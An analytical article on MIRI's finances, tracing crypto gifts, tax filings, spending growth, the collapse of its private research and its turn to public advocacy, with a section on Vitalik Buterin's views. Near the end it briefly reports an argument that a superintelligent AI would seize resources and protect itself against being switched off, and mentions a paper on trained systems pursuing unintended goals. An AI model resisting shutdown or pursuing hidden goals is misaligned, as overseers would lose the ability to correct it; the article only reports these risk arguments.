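MIRI's tax filings, as ProPublica lists them, show losses on sales of assets of $129,329 in 2014 and $495,133 in 2021. These figures don't establish that MIRI lost the money by selling tokens after a fall in price, although it had received large token gifts shortly before or during both years.

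The same line of the tax filing covers tokens, shares and equipment, and the largest component varies from year to year. In 2022 it showed a gain of $4,183, a $5,213 gain on tokens minus a loss of about $1,000 on equipment. In 2024 it showed a gain of $274,675, all but $271 of it from shares. Because the line is a net figure, a gain on one asset can hide a large loss on another.

MIRI's filing for 2014, which Siviq reproduces, lists revenue of $1,127,845 and gross receipts of $2,128,774. Gross receipts include the full proceeds of asset sales, while revenue includes only the gain or loss. The difference implies that MIRI sold assets with a book value of about $1 million for about $870,000. That is twice the fall in its probable XRP holding, so MIRI must have either sold other assets too or swapped XRP for bitcoin and then sold the bitcoin, in which case the filing would count the same money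 twice. Either way, the $129,329 loss could have come from XRP, bitcoin, shares or some mixture.

The 2021 loss is even harder to trace. MIRI received $20,584,938 in non-cash gifts that year, according to Intellispect, about $614,000 more than the published value of the MKR and ether. The difference could come from shares, smaller token gifts, or a gap between the MKR's value on the day it arrived and the price MIRI got for it. MIRI's audit reports for 2023 to 2025 give figures only from 2022 onwards, so they do not explain the loss.

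The losses were manageable. The 2014 loss equaled about 14 percent of that year's spending, and the 2021 loss about 7 percent. MIRI also reported a gain of $365,806 on sales of assets in 2013, nearly three times the 2014 loss, and did not give a cause for that in its filings either.

### Donors outside the United States

Most countries that offer tax relief for donations limit it to charities they recognise, and MIRI is a US charity. A donor in Canada who sends ether directly to MIRI will usually get no Canadian tax relief.

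An intermediary charity in the donor's own country can solve this problem by receiving the gift, issuing a tax receipt and then making a grant to the foreign organisation. Rethink Charity Forward (RC Forward) did this for the Canadian ether investor who gave in 2018. MIRI credited Colm Ó Riain, who worked on its fundraising, with setting up several such arrangements for donors in other countries.

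Money given through these channels depends on a second organisation, may arrive later, and appears in MIRI's records as a grant from a fund, which makes its origin harder to trace. Canadian law also gives donors less reason to donate tokens than US law does. Canada waives capital gains tax on gifts of listed shares but not on gifts of cryptocurrency. A Canadian with ether that has risen a hundredfold owes the same tax on the gain, and gets a valuable receipt, whether they donate the ether or sell it and donate the cash.

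The two largest crypto gifts MIRI received before 2021, one from a Canadian donor and one of ether in May 2017, both seem to have come from outside the US, so the US tax deduction probably explains very little of either. The Canadian donor may well have cared about a Canadian tax receipt. The two gifts totaled just over $2 million, compared with about $1.5 million from the named crypto donors of December 2017, some of whom may have used the US deduction.

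### Donors in legal trouble

Ben Delo co-founded BitMEX, a cryptocurrency trading platform. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) announced that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to give to work on the long-term future of humanity, including risks from advanced AI. Delo came to the partnership through Effective Giving UK, an effective altruism organisation that advises wealthy donors and later became Longview Philanthropy.

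Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was supposed to include some of this money. MIRI announced that about $6.24 million would come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from its partnership with Delo. His share was nearly a fifth of the grant and about a tenth of MIRI's expected budget for the two years it covered.

In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Delo and other BitMEX executives with wilfully failing to set up proper checks against money laundering. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership before receiving any money from him. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all the grants that Delo was meant to support, according to an update to Karnofsky's announcement. The size of MIRI's grant did not change. Delo pleaded guilty in February 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

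MIRI was lucky that Open Philanthropy had awarded the grant and had two other very rich funders who could replace Delo. If he had promised $1.46 million to MIRI directly, MIRI would have had to choose between taking money from someone under indictment and finding a tenth of its budget elsewhere. It might already have hired people because of the promise. Delo paid for none of the grant, so none of it should be counted as crypto money, even though MIRI thanked him for it at the time.

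The gift from Alameda Research carried a different risk, because MIRI received it. Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda and FTX. Both companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The $132,226 that MIRI lists from Alameda may include some matching money from other donors.

MIRI has not published the date of the gift, but it lists donors as "past" contributors if they gave less than $500 in the previous five years, and Alameda was among them on 30 April 2026. Bankman-Fried started the firm in late 2017, so all but perhaps a few hundred dollars must have arrived between then and the end of April 2021, at least a year and a half before the bankruptcy.

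The date matters because a charity can lose a gift even if it did nothing wrong. When a US company goes bankrupt, those managing its estate can sometimes recover gifts it made while insolvent, to repay its creditors. Federal law covers gifts made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often cover gifts made up to four years before. If Alameda gave the money before November 2018, the gift was probably safe from both. If it gave between then and November 2020, the estate would have needed state law. If it gave between November 2020 and April 2021, the estate could have used either.

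The FTX estate is not known to have asked MIRI for the money. At the end of 2022, seven weeks after the bankruptcy, MIRI owed $58,999 in total, less than half the amount of the gift. Its accounts for the following three years list no debt to the estate and mention no legal claim, though MIRI could still have returned a small sum without listing it separately. The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims, so a new one now looks very unlikely. Repaying the whole gift would have cost MIRI about 2 percent of a year's spending.

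A similar problem with one of MIRI's anonymous donors would be far more serious. The MKR gift alone was more than a hundred times as large as Alameda's, and MIRI spent it over several years. There is no sign that anything was wrong with that money. MIRI called the donor a long-time supporter and presumably knew who the donor was, but outsiders cannot check where the money came from.

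## What did MIRI do with the money from the 2017 boom?

The crypto gifts of 2017 gave MIRI reserves that let it expand faster than it had planned. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020, much of it for a new and mostly unpublished line of research that its leaders had largely given up on by the end of 2020. But MIRI already wanted to grow before any of the ether arrived, and over those four years Open Philanthropy gave it more than twice as much as the known crypto donors did.

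### Plans from before the boom

In 2016 MIRI was spending less than $2 million a year and wanted to spend about twice that. Nate Soares, then its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop putting extra time into fundraising. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $500,000, MIRI (2016) hoped for "another doubling of the research team". But that autumn's fundraiser raised $589,248 against a goal of $750,000. Later gifts made up the shortfall, but MIRI still called itself "fairly funding-constrained".

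Open Philanthropy could have paid for most of the growth itself. It considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of strong reservations about the research. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics had reviewed a selection of MIRI's recent results. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought MIRI's main agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other research it could fund. It gave the $500,000 partly because it was unsure of this judgment, since few people were qualified to assess the work. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

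MIRI's turn towards engineering also came before the crypto money. In April 2017, a month before the first large ether gift, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* described a budget of about $2.25 million, plans to hire software engineers, and exploratory research that MIRI would keep private until at least late that year. Senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, sooner than they previously had. They worried that publishing some of their results might speed up its arrival and leave less time for safety work.

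MIRI hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI systems, that would let people understand a system's reasoning and choose its aims. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI's earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. This made it much easier to turn money into research. Soares added that MIRI's recent "financial success" was enough for it to pursue new directions as well as the old ones.

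Open Philanthropy made the largest commitment of 2017. In October it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A machine-learning researcher whom one of Open Philanthropy's advisers considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. On balance, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, but it saw a better case than before that the work might be extremely valuable. The yearly payment of $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase also depended on whether MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere.

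### Three targets and twice the money

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The fundraiser had three targets:

| Target | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $625,000 | the planned hiring in 2018, probably followed by a slowdown or halt in 2019 |
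| $850,000 | the full two-year plan, which would roughly double the research staff |
| $1.25 million | hiring about twice as fast, or higher salaries |

MIRI based these figures on a runway of a year and a half, up from one year previously. It excluded large one-off gifts because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It then received several such gifts, and the fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice the highest target. MIRI later wrote that the unexpected success of 2017 let it pursue its growth plans "with a lot more confidence" and helped its recruiting.

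MIRI now had the money to hire twice as fast as planned, but it didn't manage to. It added three researchers in 2018. By December 2019 it had eight more than two years earlier and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20, according to MIRI (2019). That is slightly below the original plan. MIRI probably couldn't find enough suitable people, since it had warned from the start that it did not know how quickly it could find them.

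Much of the extra money therefore went to finding researchers, paying them better and housing them. MIRI (2018) listed decisions that the unexpected support had changed. It ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops on AI risk for programmers and computer scientists, took on more summer interns, and raised the pay of staff who had accepted low salaries to save it money. It also became more willing to pay market rates for senior people such as Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. ProPublica lists Kmett's pay for 2019 as $428,513, more than three times what Soares earned.

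MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists costs of about $170,000 for nine interns and about $300,000 for securing and fitting out a larger office. MIRI began paying for the office two months before it could move in, because few other offices were suitable and this one needed renovation. MIRI recruited one full-time employee and four interns from the 2018 workshop participants, and by the end of 2019 the workshops had become its usual source of new staff.

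The tax filings that ProPublica lists show how far MIRI's spending exceeded its own forecasts. The date of each forecast is in brackets.

| Year | Income | Spending | Forecast spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $1.83 million | $3.10 million |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $2.25 million (April 2017) | $7.65 million |
| 2018 | $5.71 million | $3.66 million | $2.8 million (December 2017) | $8.91 million |
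| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $3.5 million (December 2017), $4.8 million (November 2018) | $8.62 million |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $6.8 million (December 2019) | $9.56 million |

In 2018 MIRI spent slightly more than it had planned to spend in 2019. In 2019 it spent 73 percent more than it had forecast in December 2017, although it had one or two fewer new researchers than the forecast assumed. Salaries made up a little over half of the increase in spending between 2017 and 2020.

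### Would MIRI have grown anyway?

MIRI needed crypto to fund its planned hiring. Without crypto, the December 2017 fundraiser would still have raised about $850,000, almost exactly what MIRI wanted for its full two-year plan. But MIRI had set its fundraising targets with the $1.01 million ether gift of May already in its reserves. Without that gift, it would have needed to raise $1.01 million more by the start of 2019. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations up to that date, apart from Open Philanthropy's, would arrive during the fundraiser, so each target would have been about $340,000 higher, and $850,000 would have missed even the lowest one.

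Donors closed most of this gap during 2018. MIRI counted 23 percent of that year's donations as crypto, which must include the gift from Canada. Excluding crypto, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $2.5 million in 2018. By the start of 2019, MIRI would have been only about $200,000 short of what its two-year plan required. But it could not have known this in January 2018, and might well have hired more slowly until the money came in. The estimate also assumes that the other donors would have given just as much, although some of them gave in December 2017 to get a match that the poker players paid in bitcoin.

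Open Philanthropy's grant of October 2017 probably did not depend on crypto either. Other donors had to provide about $1.25 million a year, and in 2017 they gave roughly $2 million excluding crypto. MIRI has pointed out that its 2017 income excluding crypto, about $3.4 million, was 1.5 times that of 2016. But about two thirds of the increase came from Open Philanthropy, whose payments rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million, while non-crypto giving by everyone else grew by a fifth at most.

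Crypto gifts may have led Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more in later years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could make good use of it and other donors still covered half, so a larger budget funded by crypto could have led to bigger grants. According to MIRI (2019), Open Philanthropy's support rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. (The 2019 figure may be too low, because MIRI put the new two-year grant behind this increase at $2,112,500, while Open Philanthropy puts it at $2,652,500.) By then, though, a committee was setting the size of Open Philanthropy's grants to several of its largest grantees in effective altruism. In 2020 its support reached $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had evidently stopped requiring others to cover half, so crypto gifts are less likely to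 have determined the size of its grants.

Crypto's effect is easier to see in the spending beyond the plan. MIRI spent $9.7 million in 2018 and 2019 together, $3.4 million more than it had forecast in December 2017. The crypto gifts of 2017 and 2018, including the one from Canada, came to about $3.7 million, enough to cover the extra spending if ordinary donors and Open Philanthropy paid for the original plan. But MIRI's net assets also grew by $5.5 million between the end of 2016 and the end of 2019, so it is equally possible to say that the crypto stayed in reserve and other people's donations paid the salaries.

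Either way, MIRI could promise those salaries because it had the reserves. Without the boom, it would probably have reached a budget of $3.5 million by about 2019, as planned, but a budget of $6 million that year seems much less likely.

### The slump of 2018 and 2019

The fall in crypto prices did not hurt MIRI much at first. Its 2018 fundraiser had a main target of $500,000, the gap between what it had already raised that year and what it expected to spend on normal operations in 2019. The campaign raised nearly twice that but missed a higher target of $1.2 million. Matching funds supplied about 37 percent of the total, according to MIRI, and replaced some of the crypto money. Donations for the year fell by only 12 percent. MIRI described 2017 as an outlier driven by crypto gifts at a market high, and thought crypto giving might recover in 2019 if prices did.

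Donations did not recover in that winter's fundraiser, which brought in $601,120 from about 259 donors, against a goal of $1 million. MIRI listed eight possible reasons, without ranking them, and wrote that it didn't know how much each one mattered. The first on the list was low crypto prices, ether's in particular. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before they gave again. For 2019 as a whole, MIRI took in $4.8 million and spent $6.1 million, its first large deficit in the decade.

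Crypto prices are a good explanation for the fall from 2017, when about $1.65 million of the fundraiser came in cryptocurrency, but a poor one for the fall from 2018. Holders of cryptocurrency gave only about $57,000 to the 2018 fundraiser, so even if they had all stopped giving, this would account for just a sixth of the $351,000 drop the following year. Matching campaigns, another reason on MIRI's list, account for far more. MIRI took part in three in 2018 and one in 2019. The professional poker players' campaign alone matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI in 2018, equal to nearly two thirds of the drop.

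Two of MIRI's other reasons were side effects of the expansion. Several donors disagreed with the policy of keeping research private or felt they could not judge MIRI without more published work. MIRI also suspected that some supporters saw its larger budget and decided their money would do more good elsewhere. The remaining reasons included changes to US tax law, former donors who had left well-paid jobs to work on such problems directly, and chance. One to four large donors strongly affected each fundraiser's result, and there were no very large gifts in 2019.

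Despite the deficit, MIRI's net assets fell by only about $285,000 over 2019, probably because investment gains, which the income figure leaves out, covered most of the shortfall. MIRI entered 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years, close to what it wanted. A few months later, a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy and some smaller grants put MIRI in what it called "an unexpectedly good position" to grow.

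### What became of the research

In December 2019 Soares still expected exciting results "reasonably soon", though progress had been slower than he had hoped. A year later he judged that the part of the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). He was unsure whether the problem was the theory, MIRI's execution, or the difficulty of the subject. Some staff on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to different experiments.

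This does not show that Open Philanthropy's doubts in 2016 were right, because they concerned MIRI's older, more mathematical agenda. MIRI warned donors in its December 2017 appeal that most of what it tried would not work. But it published so little of the research that the donors who paid for the expansion had very little to judge it by, then or later.

Some of the extra spending may have had other benefits. Crypto money helped MIRI run a larger research internship programme in 2018 than it otherwise would have. One of the interns, Evan Hubinger, was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained AI system could come to pursue a goal different from the one its training rewarded. MIRI was very happy with the discussion and research that followed, and hired Hubinger the same year. He might have been an intern even without the crypto money.

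MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, the year it lost faith in the new research. It went over budget partly because it moved staff to more rural areas during the pandemic. MIRI held no winter fundraiser, because it had already received strong support and wanted to settle its plans before asking for more. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, and had not yet decided what its main research would be.

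## How did the 2021 gifts carry MIRI through the next five years?

The two crypto gifts of May 2021 equaled about three fifths of MIRI's spending from 2021 to 2025. They let MIRI give up its main research, go without a fundraiser until December 2025, and build new teams before asking the public to pay for them. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. Most of the money that refilled its reserves in early 2026 came from Dustin Moskovitz, who did not make his fortune in crypto.

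### One gift in five instalments

The anonymous donor of the 3,001 MKR allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025, according to MIRI's announcement of the gift. The announcement mentions no limit on what MIRI could spend the money on.

MIRI sold the tokens soon after they arrived, so a gift made near a market peak worked like a five-year grant in dollars. The yearly $2.5 million covered 36 to 47 percent of MIRI's spending up to 2024. It was larger than all new donations combined in each year from 2022 to 2024, and in 2024 it was more than four times as large.

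MIRI's accounts closely match the schedule. Its time-restricted money, which it may use only after a certain date, fell by exactly $2.5 million a year, from $11,085,297 at the end of 2022 to $8,585,297 at the end of 2023 and $6,085,297 at the end of 2024. None was left by the end of 2025. MIRI's total restricted net assets were slightly higher, at $9.0 million at the end of 2023 and $6.3 million at the end of 2024. Nearly all of the difference was money for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

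Each time-restricted balance is $492,468 higher than the announced schedule implies. MIRI has not explained this, but it probably recorded the MKR at its market value on arrival, about $16.09 million, and then sold it for 3 percent less. That would also explain nearly all of the $495,133 loss on sales of assets in MIRI's 2021 tax filing.

The $2.5 million annual limit on the MKR gift probably never forced MIRI to spend less than it wanted, because MIRI could pay the rest of each year's costs from other savings. It had $12.2 million in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2022, more than twice what it had spent that year, and still had $9.0 million at the end of 2024. The schedule guaranteed that some of the gift would be left in 2025, but MIRI was also spending its unrestricted money slowly, so it might well have saved some of the gift anyway.

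### Living off the reserves

The table shows how MIRI's finances changed after the gifts. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from the tax filings that ProPublica lists, and the 2025 figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Year | Contributions | MKR money newly available | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $2.50 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million |
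| 2022 | $1.60 million | $2.50 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $2.50 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $2.50 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million |
| 2025 | $2.29 million | $5.59 million | $7.66 million | $12.37 million |

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI received about $3.4 million in contributions and spent about $18.7 million. The gap is this large partly because MIRI counted the whole MKR gift as income in 2021. Its tax filings therefore show a surplus of $18.8 million that year, followed by deficits totaling $13.4 million over the next three. Spreading the gift over the years in which MIRI could use it reduces the total deficit to $5.9 million. Vitalik Buterin's ether and the $9.6 million MIRI had at the end of 2020 were more than enough to cover that.

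Net assets fell by $14.4 million over those three years, about $1 million more than the combined deficits. The difference arose in 2022, when MIRI reported a deficit of $3.4 million but its net assets fell by $5.9 million. The deficit was smaller because it excludes that year's unrealised loss on shares. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives this loss as $2,430,345, within $12 of the 2022 difference. Unrealised gains over the next two years offset about $1.5 million of the loss.

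After 2022 the investments became an important source of income. Between 2023 and 2025 MIRI earned about $4.75 million from dividends, interest and rising share prices, while donors gave it $4.1 million.

Without the two gifts of May 2021, MIRI would have started 2022 with less than $10 million. With the same spending and fundraising, it would have almost run out of money by the end of 2023. It would have had to cut its staff much further or raise another several million dollars during 2022 and 2023, when it had no new strategy to show donors.

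### From alignment research to public warning

MIRI's change of direction began before the gifts arrived. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling back the research it had started in 2017. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* described its leaders as "regrouping, weighing our options". Five months later, MIRI had $20 million more in funding.

MIRI then shrank. Its spending fell by 31 percent between 2020, when its team was largest, and 2022. It published no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. It began moving into communications and governance in 2023 and announced the new strategy in early 2024. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Malo Bourgon,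 who had been running MIRI's operations, became chief executive.

MIRI's audited accounts show how quickly its spending followed:

| Year | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.58 million | $0.19 million |
| 2023 | $5.10 million | $0.95 million |
| 2024 | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |

The table understates the change, because MIRI now counts most of its governance work as research. MIRI had 28 employees in 2024, and its tax return (Form 990) for that year lists three publications from 2024. One is about how countries could verify an international agreement on AI development, and the other two are about the limits of safety tests and how regulators should treat them. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research.

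One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the new direction but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills. MIRI seems to have dealt with this largely by employing different people. Between 2023 and 2025, its research salaries fell from $3.3 million to $1.3 million, while its outreach salaries rose from $0.4 million to $1.8 million. Part of that shift may be because MIRI now counts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as members of its communications team.

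These changes at first produced little that outsiders could see. MIRI said 2024 looked quiet in large part because it was busy making the shift. Its communications staff were spending more time on long projects than on responding to the news. The largest of these projects was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list.

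The book is another example of what reserves can pay for. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, up from $250 the year before, and its outreach budget included almost $1 million for outside contractors. It took in $377,593 from book sales and royalties, but reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI wrote the book to raise an alarm rather than to make money, and thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

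### The fundraiser of December 2025

MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser at the end of 2024, its first in five years, but called it off. It had spent less than it expected and the stocks it held had done well, so it projected $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. MIRI generally tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve so that it can hire people and start long projects without worrying about the next fundraiser.

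A year later MIRI no longer met that goal. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, or more than $10 million if it grew quickly. Two years of spending at $8 million a year would take $16 million, so MIRI set out to raise $6 million. It also set a higher target of $10 million, which would let it hire and start new projects much faster. It didn't know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, partly because it didn't know how much money it would have.

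The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the lower target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF's $1.6 million match supplied the rest. The donors gave 71 percent of their total on or after Christmas Day, and almost a third on 31 December alone. According to MIRI, 195 of them had never given before, and they supplied 38 percent of the $1.8 million.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its strongest ever, which is true only if SFF's match counts. In December 2017 donors gave about $2.2 million, not counting the poker players' matching money. But most of what MIRI raised that month was cryptocurrency, and only about $850,000 was ordinary money. In 2025 people gave at least $1.68 million in ordinary money, about twice as much, while prices had risen by far less. MIRI's support outside crypto therefore seems to have grown, even though it had changed its strategy and hadn't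 held a fundraiser for six years.

MIRI suggested in a footnote to its account of the fundraiser that weak crypto markets may have reduced donations, because crypto-linked donors had given it substantial support in past booms. Bitcoin ended 2025 about 30 percent below its October peak, and ether 40 percent below its August peak. The tokens MIRI received in all of 2025 were worth less than a tenth of those it received in the December 2017 fundraiser.

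Falling prices could be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Bitcoin ended 2025 about 30 percent above its 2021 peak, so people who had held it since then could still afford large gifts. MIRI also received few tokens in 2024, when prices were rising, although it wasn't asking for money then. And the donor who offered MIRI $2.9 million a few weeks after the fundraiser was probably an ether investor, which suggests that some crypto-linked donors still had money to give.

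### The gifts of early 2026

Before January 2026, MIRI expected to spend much of the year raising money. The anonymous donor's $2.9 million brought the fundraiser's total to $6.3 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and these two gifts had "roughly tripled our reserves" and would make it much more confident about hiring.

If MIRI would otherwise have had $10 million, the new money brought it to about $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much, a little short of triple. That would cover more than three years of spending at $8 million a year, or about two years and seven months at $10 million. Moskovitz supplied about three fifths of the new money and the anonymous donor less than a fifth, whereas crypto gifts made up at least 77 percent of contributions in 2021.

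MIRI's latest audited accounts, which its auditors signed on 15 July 2026, cover only 2025. MIRI spent $7.66 million that year, 8 percent more than it had estimated in its appeal. It received $2.29 million in contributions, which is too little to include both the donations from the fundraiser and SFF's match, so the match probably counts towards 2026, like the two large gifts. MIRI plans to publish its 2026 accounts in late 2027. It held less than $200,000 in tokens at the end of 2025, so the fall in crypto prices during 2026 can't have reduced its own savings much, unless it received a large gift in tokens that year and kept them.

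### Did the reserves give MIRI too much freedom?

The 2021 gifts arguably made MIRI more honest about its own work. A charity that has to win over donors every December has a reason to continue a failing project, or at least to describe it kindly. In 2021, MIRI had enough money to drop its failed research and spend about two years looking for something better. It could then hire people for a book and a governance programme that would take some time to produce results. Most of its earlier donors had been funding technical research and might not have funded this change in advance.

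A MIRI employee, giving personal views, defended this way of working in the public comments on the 2025 appeal. MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual projects that each have a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. The employee thought the research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing, and considered the book a clear success. In the employee's view, donors who want to buy a specific, known result should give less of their money to MIRI.

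This defence did not satisfy the reader who had asked for a list of MIRI's recent work and its costs. The reader pointed out that other charities also change their plans often, but still have to tell donors which projects succeeded, how they know, and how they spent the money. The employee named a few successes and lessons, but conceded that MIRI's past projects did little to help an outsider judge its future ones. That leaves donors to rely mainly on their trust in the people who run MIRI. Charities that depend on new donations can rarely risk giving such an answer.

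Between 2021 and 2024, MIRI had little need to justify itself to donors. In 2024 it spent $22,430 on fundraising, about 0.3 percent of its budget. When a reader complained that its update at the end of that year gave hardly any details of its work, a member of its communications staff agreed that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal. MIRI spent about $6.5 million on outreach over the three years to the end of 2025, nearly all of it before knowing whether its supporters would pay for that work. According to filings listed by ProPublica, it also raised Yudkowsky's pay from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, and it didn't have to defend that decision in a fundraising campaign.

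Contributions fell from $1.6 million in 2022 to $0.6 million in 2024 while MIRI was barely asking donors for money, so the fall doesn't show that they disliked the new strategy. Asking so little also meant that MIRI learned almost nothing about what they thought. MIRI wrote in its 2025 appeal that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

The reserves were probably good for MIRI in 2021 and 2022, when it had no plan that donors could have judged. Skipping a fundraiser was much harder to justify by late 2024, when MIRI had a public strategy, two growing teams and a book on the way. It called off its appeal that year partly because the stock market had gone up, but even a small campaign would have given it some idea of its support before it spent another $7.7 million.

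Still, a public fundraiser can measure only part of the financial support that MIRI's future depends on. About 350 people gave $1.8 million in December 2025, after weeks of appeals. Within a few months, Moskovitz alone had given more than five times as much.

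## What have the donors said about AI risk, and what else did they fund?

Vitalik Buterin has given MIRI about $5.4 million and is the only one of its big crypto donors to have written at length about the danger from AI, unless one counts Jaan Tallinn as one. Buterin thinks AI could kill everyone, but he has put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10 percent. Most of his giving has gone to other causes. The anonymous donors gave about three quarters of MIRI's crypto-linked money, and there is no public record of their reasons.

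### An essay from before the first gift

In July 2016 Buterin published an essay urging people who study existential risk and people who work on cryptoeconomics to listen to each other. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rewards and penalties that keep a blockchain's users honest. Tallinn commented on an early draft. Buterin made his first known gift to MIRI seventeen months after publishing the essay.

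Buterin argued that people working on AI safety and cryptoeconomics face the same basic problem of how a simple system with fixed rules can control a much cleverer one whose behaviour nobody can predict. An AI told to cure cancer might conclude that the most reliable method is to kill everyone, which satisfies the instructions but not the intention behind them. Programs on Ethereum have a similar weakness, because their rules are fixed and people look for profitable moves that the programmers didn't foresee. Someone had just done this to The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In Buterin's rough comparison, AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics the IQs are 5 and 150.

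Buterin thought the two fields could share methods. One was compulsory delays, which give people time to notice that something has gone wrong. The DAO's investors had a chance of recovering their money only because its rules included one. Another was mathematical proof, which programmers can sometimes use to show that a program will never do a particular thing, such as pay out money in less than seven days. A third was to have several teams build the same component separately, so that one team's mistake doesn't spread everywhere. He also recommended a theory of cooperation from AI safety circles, in which programs can rely on each other because each can commit to running code that rewards the other for cooperating. MIRI was working on closely related problems at the time.

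This essay is the best evidence about Buterin's motives because he wrote it before both of his known gifts and before the 2017 boom. He was clearly interested in AI risk before he needed somewhere to donate. But the essay doesn't mention MIRI or estimate how likely a catastrophe is. His better-known statements date from 2022 or later and may not match what he thought when he donated.

### How worried is Buterin?

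In a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Buterin mostly defended technology and wrote that delaying it by even a decade does enormous harm. He made an exception for AI because he thought it might be a new kind of mind that replaces humans as the dominant species, rather than another tool like the printing press.

Buterin's argument for why superintelligent AI might kill everyone is close to MIRI's, and Nate Soares was among those who reviewed a draft. Whatever goal a superintelligent system has, collecting resources and protecting itself will probably help it achieve that goal. The Earth is full of resources, and humans might try to switch the system off. Engineers could try to give it the goal of protecting people, but nobody knows how to do this in a way that will hold up in unexpected situations. Buterin called the argument a speculative hypothesis but thought it was "worth worrying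 at least a little bit" because it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny, a milder position than MIRI's.

The essay mentions a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. Buterin's own estimate of a terrible outcome was about 10 percent that year. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he lowered it to 8 or 9 percent, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than over the previous year. He also suspected that companies had become somewhat more cautious, though he wasn't convinced.

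The argument from slow progress looks much weaker now. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin was warning by January 2025 that superintelligence might arrive in as little as five years and that a good outcome was not the obvious default. He may well have raised his estimate since.

MIRI's claim that everyone will die applies if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, whereas Buterin's 10 percent also covers futures in which nobody builds one. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because in the 2023 essay he expected somebody to build one eventually unless a world government could find and stop every small group working on it. So he must think humanity has a good chance of surviving a superintelligence.

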